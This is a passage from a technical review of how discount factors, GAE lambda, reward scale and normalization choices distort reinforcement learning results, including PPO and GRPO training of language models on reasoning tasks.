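The equivalence also requires rescaling the rewards and the learning rate. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, a lower discount factor gave more accurate values when data were scarce, but an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights worked about as well. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that learning from a small or patchy fixed dataset also calls for a lower discount factor, although this biases the policy.

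These results complicate any comparison between a method trained with a discount factor of 0.95 and one trained with 0.99, because the two differ both in how much later rewards count and in how strongly training is protected against errors in the data.

### Low discounts and uneven gaps

Lower discount factors can help, but they often fail badly in practice. The usual explanation is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. In states far from a reward, a low discount factor makes this gap tiny, and small errors in the value estimates can then hide it. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested this explanation in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* and found that it needed revising.

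They first confirmed that the best discount factor depends on the task. In one small grid, an agent had 12 steps to collect several objects. With a high discount factor, the best policy made a long trip to the most valuable object first and ran out of time, whereas with a low one it picked up a nearer object on the way and collected everything.

To study learning separately from the objective, they built a chain of 50 cells with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right end. Moving left is the best policy at every discount, so any failure must come from the learning process. They also updated every cell in turn, which ruled out poor exploration as a cause. An agent that stored a separate value for each cell found the best policy at every discount. When neighbouring cells shared weights, as in a simple approximation, learning failed below a certain discount, even though the shared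 weights could still represent the correct values exactly. This threshold rose as more cells shared a weight.

Van Seijen and colleagues made two changes that should have mattered if small gaps were to blame:

- They multiplied all rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger. The results hardly changed.
- They added 100 to all action values, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Again the results hardly changed.

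They proposed instead that the gaps vary too much in size between states. In a version of the chain without randomness or the penalty, the gap is multiplied by γ with each extra step from the reward. The gap in the cell next to the reward is therefore about 1.6 times as large as the gap 48 steps further away at γ = 0.99, about 160 times as large at γ = 0.9, and almost 300 trillion times as large at γ = 0.5. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 doesn't change these ratios. An approximation that spreads its errors evenly over the cells can then be accurate enough near the reward but useless far away.

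Van Seijen and colleagues' remedy, logarithmic Q-learning, learns values on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios become equal differences. With it, the shared weights worked at low discounts too. They also built a logarithmic version of DQN and tuned both it and standard DQN on six Atari games. Standard DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96, where it performed strongly across 55 games. Discounts of 0.1 and 0.5 did not improve on this. They suggest that other settings, inherited from DQN, may not suit such low discounts.

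The chain experiment shows that the poor results came from how the agent represented and updated its values, and that a short horizon alone would not have caused them. The Atari result is less clear because better learning at 0.96 and a better match with the game score could both have contributed.

### High discounts and the average reward

Near γ = 1, the difficulty has a different source, and a simple change to the rewards removes much of it. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result of 1962 about tasks that never end. It splits the value of a state into three parts:

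V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + (relative value of s) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

Here r̄ is the average reward per step under the current policy. The first part is the same for every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose between actions, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their example, an agent moves round a loop of three states and earns 3 on one of the three moves, for an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner that starts from zero has to raise its estimate for every state to about 100, and a 2% error on the way can hide the important differences between states. Reward centering estimates the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, which changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

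Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. Without centering, performance got worse at high discounts. With centering, it did not, and it matched or beat the standard version at every discount they tried. These are the typical sizes of the learned values:

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
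| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The first two rows imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so the values at a discount factor of 0.999 should have been near 2,700. The uncentred agent's value estimates seem to have reached only about half that by the end of training.

The poor performance at high discounts was therefore an artifact of the rewards, and it depended on the task designer's arbitrary choice of reward offset. Adding a constant such as 4 or −8 to every reward left the best policy unchanged but greatly changed how fast the uncentered agent learned. In another task, catching falling fruit, the uncentered agent performed well at high discounts until the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering improved or maintained the performance of every deep RL algorithm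 it tested.

Centering is unsafe when episodes end. In a maze with a reward of -1 per step, it would turn every reward into zero, so the rewards would no longer favor reaching the exit. Centering therefore doesn't help with language models, because they write an answer and stop.

### How lambda shrinks a final reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as one action. The only reward comes after the last token, perhaps thousands of tokens after the step that decided the outcome. Researchers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, so someone who checked only γ would find nothing wrong.

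PPO, however, usually estimates advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which has a second decay factor. It starts from the error in the value function's prediction at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage of the action at step t is a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate error, so it relies entirely on the value function. At λ = 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ). This estimate doesn't depend on later predictions, but it contains all the randomness of the rest of the episode. Raising λ between 0 and 1 reduces reliance on the value function but adds randomness. A common default is 0.95, which comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games.

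The final reward appears only in the last error, so its direct weight is multiplied by λ for every token in between. At λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.006 after 100 tokens, as *VAPO* (2025) points out, and 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000.

This decay does no harm if the value function is accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a good reasoning step raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. An accurate value function rises by 0.2 at that step, and the token responsible gets this credit immediately and at full weight. Later errors average out to zero, so it doesn't matter that λ shrinks them.

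Suppose the value function stays at 0.5 until the checker scores the answer. Every error is zero except the last, which is 0.5 for a correct answer. A token 100 steps earlier gets 0.003 of credit, and one 1,000 steps earlier gets almost none. If the value estimate also drifts upwards by 0.001 per token, regardless of the text, each early token gets an extra 0.02, about seven times the credit that a token 100 steps from the end gets from the correct answer.

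The same decay makes it hard for the value function to improve. In standard PPO, it is trained toward V(sₜ) + Âₜ, so early in a long answer it learns almost entirely from its own later estimates.

### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues reported both problems in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (March 2025). CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems. They tested it mainly on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. With default settings, PPO made the model worse from the start, and its answers became much shorter.

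They traced the collapse to how the value function was initialized. Researchers often start it from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. A reward model tends to give unfinished text low scores, so the value function's estimates rise as the answer goes on, producing the upward drift in the example above. Earlier tokens accumulate more of this false credit, which pushes the model being trained towards shorter answers.

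Their corrected version, VC-PPO, makes two changes. It first trains the value function on complete answers from a fixed model, so that the estimates fit before the policy starts to change. It also uses separate values of λ: 1 for training the value function, so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, and a lower value for the policy, to limit noise. These are the percentages of AIME problems solved in a single attempt, with limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens:

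| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

Someone seeing only the top two results could easily have concluded that learned value functions don't work for long reasoning. The corrected version beat GRPO at both length limits, although at 16,000 tokens the two were about equal on science questions and programming problems. Yuan and colleagues describe the improvement over PPO as a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares a run at the shorter limit with one at the longer limit. With both runs at the shorter limit, the rise was from 5.6 to 41.9.

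It is harder to tell how much each change contributed. Yuan and colleagues report a run without the separate values of λ, and another set of runs that vary the policy's λ while keeping the value function's at 1. Some of the rows are nearly identical:

| Run | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without separate λs | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
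| Policy λ = 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |
| Full VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |

The run without separate λs matches the run with both λs at 1.0 on three of the four scores. If they are the same run, there was no decay, and the fall from 41.9 to 29.4 measures the effect of extra noise in the policy's updates. If the run instead used 0.95 for both the policy and the value function, the fall would show the damage done by decay. It is therefore unclear which effect the test isolates. The full version also looks more like the run at 0.99 than the one at 0.95, although the paper gives 0.95 for its main setting.

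Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the value function's preliminary training, but the published comparison has no run that leaves out only that training. After 100 steps of main training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 preliminary steps, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

### VAPO: removing one correction at a time

*VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, gives a clearer picture. It added seven changes to PPO, including the two from VC-PPO, and then removed each in turn. On the 2024 AIME, the same base model scored as follows:

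| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without preliminary value training | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without a λ that depends on answer length | 45 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The value function's starting point mattered most. Without the preliminary training, the model collapsed much as it did under standard PPO, even with all six other changes in place. Using separate λs added 27 points. Only λ concerns how the reward reaches each token, so only that part of PPO's failure is strictly a reward artifact. The bad starting point is closer to poor tuning, and neither problem is a limit of PPO.

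VAPO sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the effective horizon of λ is 5% of the answer's length, and the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths at the first token. Most of what the model learns about its early tokens must therefore come through the value function. The score of 60 suggests that a well-trained value function can carry that signal.

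VAPO also beat DAPO, a leading method without a value function, by 10 points. This doesn't show that value functions are better, because several of VAPO's changes had nothing to do with them. One of these, extra training on the model's own correct answers, added 6 points by itself.

### Setting both lambda and gamma to 1

A simpler way to avoid decay is to set λ to 1 for the policy as well. The final reward then reaches every token in full, and the value function serves only as a baseline to subtract. According to *VAPO*, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained PPO this way and did about as well as GRPO and DAPO. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes λ = γ = 1 as standard for reasoning tasks with a single final reward.

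Wang and colleagues used these settings for their PPO baseline, along with 50 steps of preliminary value training. They started from two smaller models that could already reason, and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

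PPO still trailed GRPO, but by 3 points and 1 point, compared with the 30 points that Yuan and colleagues found with default settings. Even these smaller gaps are not a clean comparison, because GRPO sampled eight answers to each question, which gave it more text to learn from at each step.

The more serious finding is that the value function could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones only when they were nearly finished, even though no decay was weakening its training signal. When Wang and colleagues plotted its estimates over the course of answers to ten randomly chosen problems, the curves for correct and incorrect answers overlapped until the last few tokens.

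These plots don't show whether a better value function was possible, because the outcome of some answers may be undecided until late. To find out, researchers would have to stop the model partway through an answer, have it finish that answer many times, and compare the success rate with the value function's estimate at that point.

SPPO avoids the problem by asking less of the value function. It estimates a single number for each question, the chance that the model will answer it correctly, and gives every token the same advantage:

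A = R − V(question)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On 200 questions kept aside for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates. The value function could also be much smaller than the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter one, used to train the 7-billion-parameter model, gave the best average of all, 58.56. SPPO reached GRPO's peak performance 5.9 times faster, because it needed only one answer per question.

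### What remains of the case against value functions

PPO with a value function can learn long reasoning, as models trained with VC-PPO and VAPO both did. VAPO's tests show that the value function's initialization and the choice of λ account for most of the original collapse. GRPO is not a neutral baseline because its reward normalization introduces biases, which the section on normalization covers.

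A value function for individual tokens still has practical drawbacks, because it takes up memory, needs training in advance and fails badly if set up carelessly. SPPO's results suggest that, at least for smaller models, one value estimate per question can be enough.

It is still unclear whether token-by-token values are worth the trouble, partly because SPPO was not compared with the PPO settings that had beaten GRPO in earlier experiments. In those experiments, by Yuan and colleagues, PPO with the policy's λ at 1 scored 29.4, also below GRPO's 35.8. With the policy's λ at 0.95 or 0.99 and the value function's still at 1, PPO scored above 41. A lower λ makes the policy depend more on the value function's estimates partway through an answer, so the improvement suggests that those estimates contained useful information. Wang and colleagues compared SPPO only with PPO that used λ = 1 for both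 the policy and the value function.

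## Checking reward scale across tasks and value functions

Reward size is the next thing to check after the discount. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. Learning can still change, because other numbers in the algorithm do not scale with the rewards.

### What a constant factor changes

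A value function usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the observed return. If the estimate is near 0, multiplying all rewards by 100 makes the error, and therefore the gradient that adjusts the network, about 100 times larger. A learning rate that suited the smaller rewards may then make training unstable. Optimizers such as Adam largely avoid this by keeping the size of each step roughly constant, but then the network has to reach outputs 100 times larger with steps of the same size.

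Many methods also give the policy a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and maximizes reward plus entropy. Its best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. That rises to more than 99.9% if the rewards are 10 times larger, and falls to just over 50% if they are 100 times smaller. Scaling the rewards therefore changes the best policy for the training objective, unless the entropy bonus is scaled by the same factor.

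Fixed thresholds also cause problems. Examples include reward clipping in Atari and the limit that many PPO implementations place on changes to the value function. With a common limit of 0.2 per round of training, a value estimate needs about 5 rounds to rise from 0 to 1 and about 500 to rise from 0 to 100.

### Two tasks in one network

When one network learns several tasks, the relative size of their rewards determines how much each task influences the updates. Suppose two tasks share two weights. The most helpful change to the weights is (1, 0) for task A and (−0.6, 0.8) for task B. These changes move the first weight in opposite directions, but their sum, (0.4, 0.8), still helps both tasks. Its dot product with each task's most helpful change is 0.4, and a positive dot product means the task improves.

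If task B's rewards are multiplied by 100, its update becomes (−60, 80) and the sum becomes (−59, 80). The dot product of the sum with task A's update is −59, so training makes the agent worse at task A. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both updates by the same factor. An observer who saw task A fail only when trained alongside task B might conclude that the tasks are incompatible or that the network is too small.

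Clipping rewards does not fully solve this, because returns also depend on how often rewards arrive. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point every 10 steps has an average return of about 10, while one that earns 1 point every 1,000 steps has an average return of about 0.1. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so researchers cannot work out the right scale in advance.

### PopArt: one agent for 57 Atari games

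The agent mentioned earlier that scored close to 0% of human performance on raw Atari rewards had this problem. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* tested a remedy that van Hasselt and colleagues had introduced for agents that learn one game at a time. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game. The network predicts a normalized value n(s), which converts back to an ordinary value by

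V(s) = σn(s) + μ

The policy and value function updates both use the normalized return, (G − μ)/σ, where G is the return, so a game with large scores no longer dominates them.

Changing μ and σ during training would also change every value the network has already learned. Suppose μ = 50, σ = 10 and the network outputs n(s) = 1 for a state, so the state's value is 60. If the statistics then move to μ = 100 and σ = 20, the same output would give a value of 120. PopArt adjusts the last layer at the same time so that n(s) becomes −2 and the value remains 60.

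The researchers added PopArt to an agent called IMPALA and trained a single policy on all 57 games. These are the median scores as a percentage of human performance:

| Rewards used in training | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Raw | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With raw rewards, the original agent learned nothing in at least half the games. The running mean return varied widely across games, passing 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeding 15 in Bowling.

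PopArt also gave the value function a separate output for each game, so the researchers trained another agent with separate outputs but no normalization. It did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra outputs didn't cause the improvement. Poor tuning is also unlikely to explain the original agent's failure, because an automatic search adjusted the learning rate and other settings for every agent. The failure on raw rewards was therefore a reward artifact, and a single network could learn all these games at about human level.

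The same paper found an unrelated obstacle in DeepMind Lab, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Earlier agents could not solve some of the tasks because they lacked the necessary actions. The researchers gave the original agent more actions before adding PopArt, which raised its average test score from 58.4% to 72.8% of human performance. If they had not added the actions, they could have mistaken the effect of the missing actions for a limit of multi-task learning.

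### Meta-World: comparing methods trained on different rewards

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or putting an object in a particular place. Researchers often train one agent on 10 of the tasks (MT10) or on all 50 (MT50) and report its average success rate. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that papers had compared methods trained on two different sets of rewards.

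The developers adapted the original rewards from a single pick-and-place template. In the pick-and-place task, the reward started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 per step on success. The developers later replaced these with rewards that ranged from 0 to 10 in every task, but did not document the change. The task score stayed the same, so a published success rate did not show which rewards the agent had trained on.

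McLean and colleagues retrained several methods on both sets, with 10 random seeds each. These are the success rates on MT10, in percent:

| Method | Published | Retrained on old rewards | Retrained on new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

All three methods are network architectures based on the theory that multi-task agents do poorly because they share the wrong information between tasks. Soft Modularization is designed to learn what each task should share. PaCo combines shared parameters with parameters for each task, and MOORE builds a shared representation from several "expert" networks kept distinct from one another. In the published figures, all from the 2024 paper on MOORE, MOORE appeared to improve on Soft Modularization by 17 points.

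However, the Soft Modularization figure came from the old rewards and the MOORE figure from the new ones. Retraining Soft Modularization on the new rewards alone reduces the gap from 16.9 points to 3.8. MOORE also scored 5.5 points lower in the rerun than in its own paper, which puts Soft Modularization ahead by 1.7 points. That lead is little reason to prefer Soft Modularization, but there is no longer evidence that MOORE has a large advantage on MT10.

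The results are less clear on MT50, where the published scores were 72.9 for MOORE and 61.0 for Soft Modularization. In one table, McLean and colleagues report nearly equal scores of 65.3 and 65.8 on the new rewards. In another, they list MOORE's retrained score as 72.0, which would put it about 6 points ahead.

PaCo's performance depended most on the choice of rewards. It did almost three times as well on the new rewards as on the old ones, so someone who had tested it only on the old ones could have dismissed its way of sharing parameters. Its published score is also uncertain, because PaCo's own paper reported 71.6, which is close to the retrained result, rather than 85.4.

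Other researchers blamed conflict between tasks, where the update for one task undoes the update for another. PCGrad finds gradients that point in opposing directions and removes the conflicting part. In the two-task example above, it would change the updates to (0.64, 0.48) for task A and (0, 80) for task B. Their sum helps task A slightly instead of harming it, so PCGrad can partly compensate for a difference in reward scale even when the tasks are compatible at equal scale.

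On the old rewards, PCGrad and Soft Modularization did better than the other methods. On the new rewards they were still the top two on MT10, but their lead on MT50 was much smaller. This suggests that some of the apparent conflict between tasks came from the rewards. (McLean and colleagues could not reproduce PCGrad's published MT10 score of 90. Their own run reached 70.5, and they suspect that the original used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.)

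Every multi-task method they tested did better on the new rewards. They attribute this to value functions being easier to learn when rewards have similar scales, noting that a simpler baseline had a much lower value loss with the new rewards. The lower loss is weak evidence compared with the higher success rates, because squared error scales with the square of the reward. Dividing all rewards by 100 would cut the loss by a factor of 10,000 even if the estimates were no better in relative terms.

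The improved results still don't show how much of the gain came from scale, because the developers rewrote the rewards instead of just dividing them. Some of the old rewards also didn't match the task score, so even a policy that maximized them would not have had a high success rate. The poor results were reward artifacts, but to isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need to keep the old rewards and divide them by a suitable constant for each task. The developers noticed a pure scale effect while designing the new rewards, when PPO did significantly better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1.

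Results were more mixed for meta-learning, in which an agent practises on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. McLean and colleagues trained two meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², on sets of 10 and 45 tasks and tested them on five unfamiliar tasks. MAML performed about equally well with either set of rewards. RL² matched MAML with the new rewards but did much worse with the old ones.

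They suggest that MAML was unaffected because its value function was linear and the code fitted it directly to each batch of data rather than by gradient descent. RL² used the same kind of value function, but its policy also took past rewards as input, and the code did not normalize them. RL²'s poor result on the old rewards matched its result in the original Meta-World paper, so its early reputation on this benchmark may also have been partly an artifact.

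### Value normalization in PPO

Reward scale also matters when there is only one task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) questioned the common belief that PPO needs too much data to train teams of agents. Researchers in this area mostly used off-policy methods, which learn from a replay buffer. Yu and colleagues tested PPO on four sets of cooperative games and found that it usually matched or outperformed these methods with a similar amount of data.

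Some of the differences were large. In a football exercise with three attackers, PPO scored in 88% of attempts, while QMix, a leading off-policy method, scored in 8%. On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, PPO won 88% of its games and QMix won 9%.

Yu and colleagues identified value normalization as one of five choices that mattered especially for PPO. Their value function learned standardized returns, and the code converted its estimates back to the original scale before calculating advantages. Normalization was critical in a task called Spread, where agents have to cover several landmarks and returns range from below −200 to 0. Their version of PPO also limited changes to the value function, as in the earlier example. With a limit of 0.2 per round, an unnormalized estimate would need about 1,000 rounds to move from 0 to −200, which could explain part of the benefit of normalization.

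Value normalization was one of five choices that contributed to PPO's success. The other four were what information the value function received, how often training reused the same data, how tightly PPO limited its updates, and how much data it collected for each update. For example, in one test, PPO failed on every selected StarCraft map when the researchers split each batch of data into four parts. PPO's reputation for needing too much data therefore seems to have come from both reward handling and poor tuning.

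Value normalization can hurt training on some tasks, although Yu and colleagues reported that it never did. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo walking tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. Value normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it significantly reduced performance on Walker2d.

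They were unsure why, but suspected that normalization changes how fast the value function learns. They also noted that an earlier study had found a benefit on the walker task. They had turned off the limit on value changes in their own experiment, which might explain the difference. If so, the effect of normalization depends on another setting, and a comparison that applies it to every method could still favour one method.

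More recent evidence supports the idea that normalization works through the value function. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a simpler relative of PPO with and without reward scaling, which divides rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Scaling helped when the value function received 1 or 10 update steps per batch of data, but had no significant effect with 100. If a method fails with large rewards, giving its value function more update steps per batch may therefore help as much as rescaling the rewards.

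### Changing only the normalization

Two papers from 2026 changed a single normalization choice and kept the rest of the training setup the same. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter language model to write programs that choose a set of items under strict rules. Some pairs of items earned a bonus when chosen together. The largest part of the reward was the solution's score divided by an estimate of the highest possible score. A solution that broke any rule got zero for this part.

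The researchers compared two ways of estimating how much the pair bonuses contribute. Suppose the bonuses are 10, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the program may choose three items, which form three pairs. The original rule multiplies the average bonus by the number of pairs, giving 5 × 3 = 15. The alternative adds the three largest bonuses, giving 24. If the items have no value of their own, a solution that scores 12 receives 0.8 under the original rule and 0.5 under the alternative.

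GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of answers, so multiplying the whole reward by a constant would make no difference. But this change affected only one part of the reward, so it altered that part's weight relative to the parts for correct formatting and working code. It also altered which solutions reached the maximum of 1.

On average, the trained models produced valid solutions to 97.8% of test problems with the original rule and 70.4% with the alternative. Most of the additional failures were solutions that broke the problem's rules. Someone who had used only the alternative rule could have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach a model to write such programs.

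The three runs with the alternative rule scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so one of them did as well as the original despite the lower average. The alternative rule seems to make failure more likely but not inevitable, and three runs are too few to estimate how much more likely.

*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. The policy, or actor, is trained to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values and to stay close to the actions in the data. A coefficient α sets the weight of the second objective. If the critic's values are much larger in one environment than in another, the same α balances the two objectives differently.

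They trained three actors with the same critic in ten environments. One divided the critic's part of the objective by the average size of the advantage, |A|. Another divided it by the average size of the Q-value, |Q|, as earlier methods had done, and the last did not normalize it. Each actor had to use one α for all ten environments, and the researchers reported the result for the best such α:

| Normalization | Average success rate |
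|---|---|
| By the size of the advantage | 49.3% |
| By the size of the Q-value | 29.5% |
| None | 24.5% |

Dividing by |Q| helps little because most of a Q-value is the value of the state, which is the same for every action. If two actions have Q-values of 101 and 99, only the difference of 2 matters for choosing between them, but the code would divide by about 100. Across the ten environments, the average advantage varied 25-fold without normalization. Dividing by |Q| reduced this to 15-fold, while dividing by |A| removed the variation. In tasks that never end, normalizing by |A|, unlike normalizing by |Q|, also protects the actor from a constant added to every reward.

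The 20-point difference between the two normalizations depends heavily on requiring all environments to share one α. When Park and colleagues chose α separately for each environment, the actor normalized by |A| reached 57.5%. In another test, with a different critic setting and no shared α for that actor, replacing |A| with |Q| lowered the average only from 47.6% to 46.3% after a million training steps, though the gap grew to about 6 points after three million. Much of the 20-point difference therefore probably comes from the difficulty of finding one α that suits every environment, and an actor normalized by |Q| may do nearly as well when researchers can tune α for each one.

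## Checking normalization in the training of language models

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of answers, which cancels out their overall scale but also affects how much each question counts. It then divides the loss for each answer by the answer's length, which affects how much each token counts. Researchers can easily mistake the effects of these two normalizations for facts about how language models learn to reason.

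### The two divisions in GRPO

For each question, the model writes G answers, and answer i receives a reward Rᵢ, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO maximizes the average over questions of

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ]

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of the new probability of its token t to the old one. The clipping works as in PPO. The original formula also has a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which researchers often leave out. The two divisions are by |oᵢ| in the first line and by std(R), the standard deviation of the group's rewards, in the second.

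When an update begins, every ratio is 1, so each token in answer i has a weight proportional to Âᵢ/|oᵢ|. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. Short correct answers get more encouragement per token than long ones. Dividing by length therefore favours long wrong answers and short correct ones, and its overall effect on answer length depends on whether wrong or correct answers dominate the updates.

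Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of questions. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of two questions, and gets one right on the first and four right on the second. Without the division, the absolute advantages add up to 1.75 for the first question and 4 for the second. With it, they add up to 5.3 and 8. The first question still counts for less, but its weight rises from 44% to 66% of the second's.

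This also changes the training objective. With large groups, and ignoring length and clipping, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over questions instead of the average of p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Raising p from 10% to 20% on one question then counts about 40% more than raising it from 50% to 60% on another, although both improve the model's accuracy equally.

If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers.

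### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason, for example by checking its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argued that GRPO's division by answer length could have caused some of the growth, because it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

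Neither division follows from the goal of earning as much reward as possible. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard gradient of the expected reward:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

For a language model, τ is a complete answer, aₜ is a token, and sₜ is the question plus the text so far. The gradient sums the terms for all tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces noise and leaves the gradient's expected direction unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives questions different weights.

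Liu and colleagues therefore removed both divisions. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses Rᵢ − mean(R) as the advantage and divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics problems with each objective and tested both resulting models on five benchmarks.

Answers grew longer under both objectives as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing even as the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. Wrong answers to the benchmark questions were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues report that the model reasoned as well as before while using fewer tokens. A larger model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 43.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, a leading result for a 7-billion-parameter base model at the time.

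A similar pattern appeared in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, which could suggest that long reasoning was emerging in Llama too. With Dr. GRPO, its answers lengthened much less.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning, which also weakens the link between that training and self-checking. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

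The PPO reproductions of the growth were not independent evidence against a quirk of GRPO, because the PPO code also divided by answer length. PPO's formula has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models, including that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the PPO project mentioned earlier. The error predates GRPO, and they suspect that it came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over tokens only changes the scale. A reader therefore can't rule out the bias from the name of the algorithm or the formula in the paper.

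### How much of the growth the bias explains

Other researchers have tested an intermediate correction. DAPO, the method without a value function mentioned earlier, divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers to a question. Suppose a group has two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. These are the factors by which each objective multiplies the advantage at each token:

| Objective | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
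|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| DAPO | 0.00091 | 0.00091 |
| Dr. GRPO with a constant of 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both treat all tokens in a group alike, although they can still weight questions differently.

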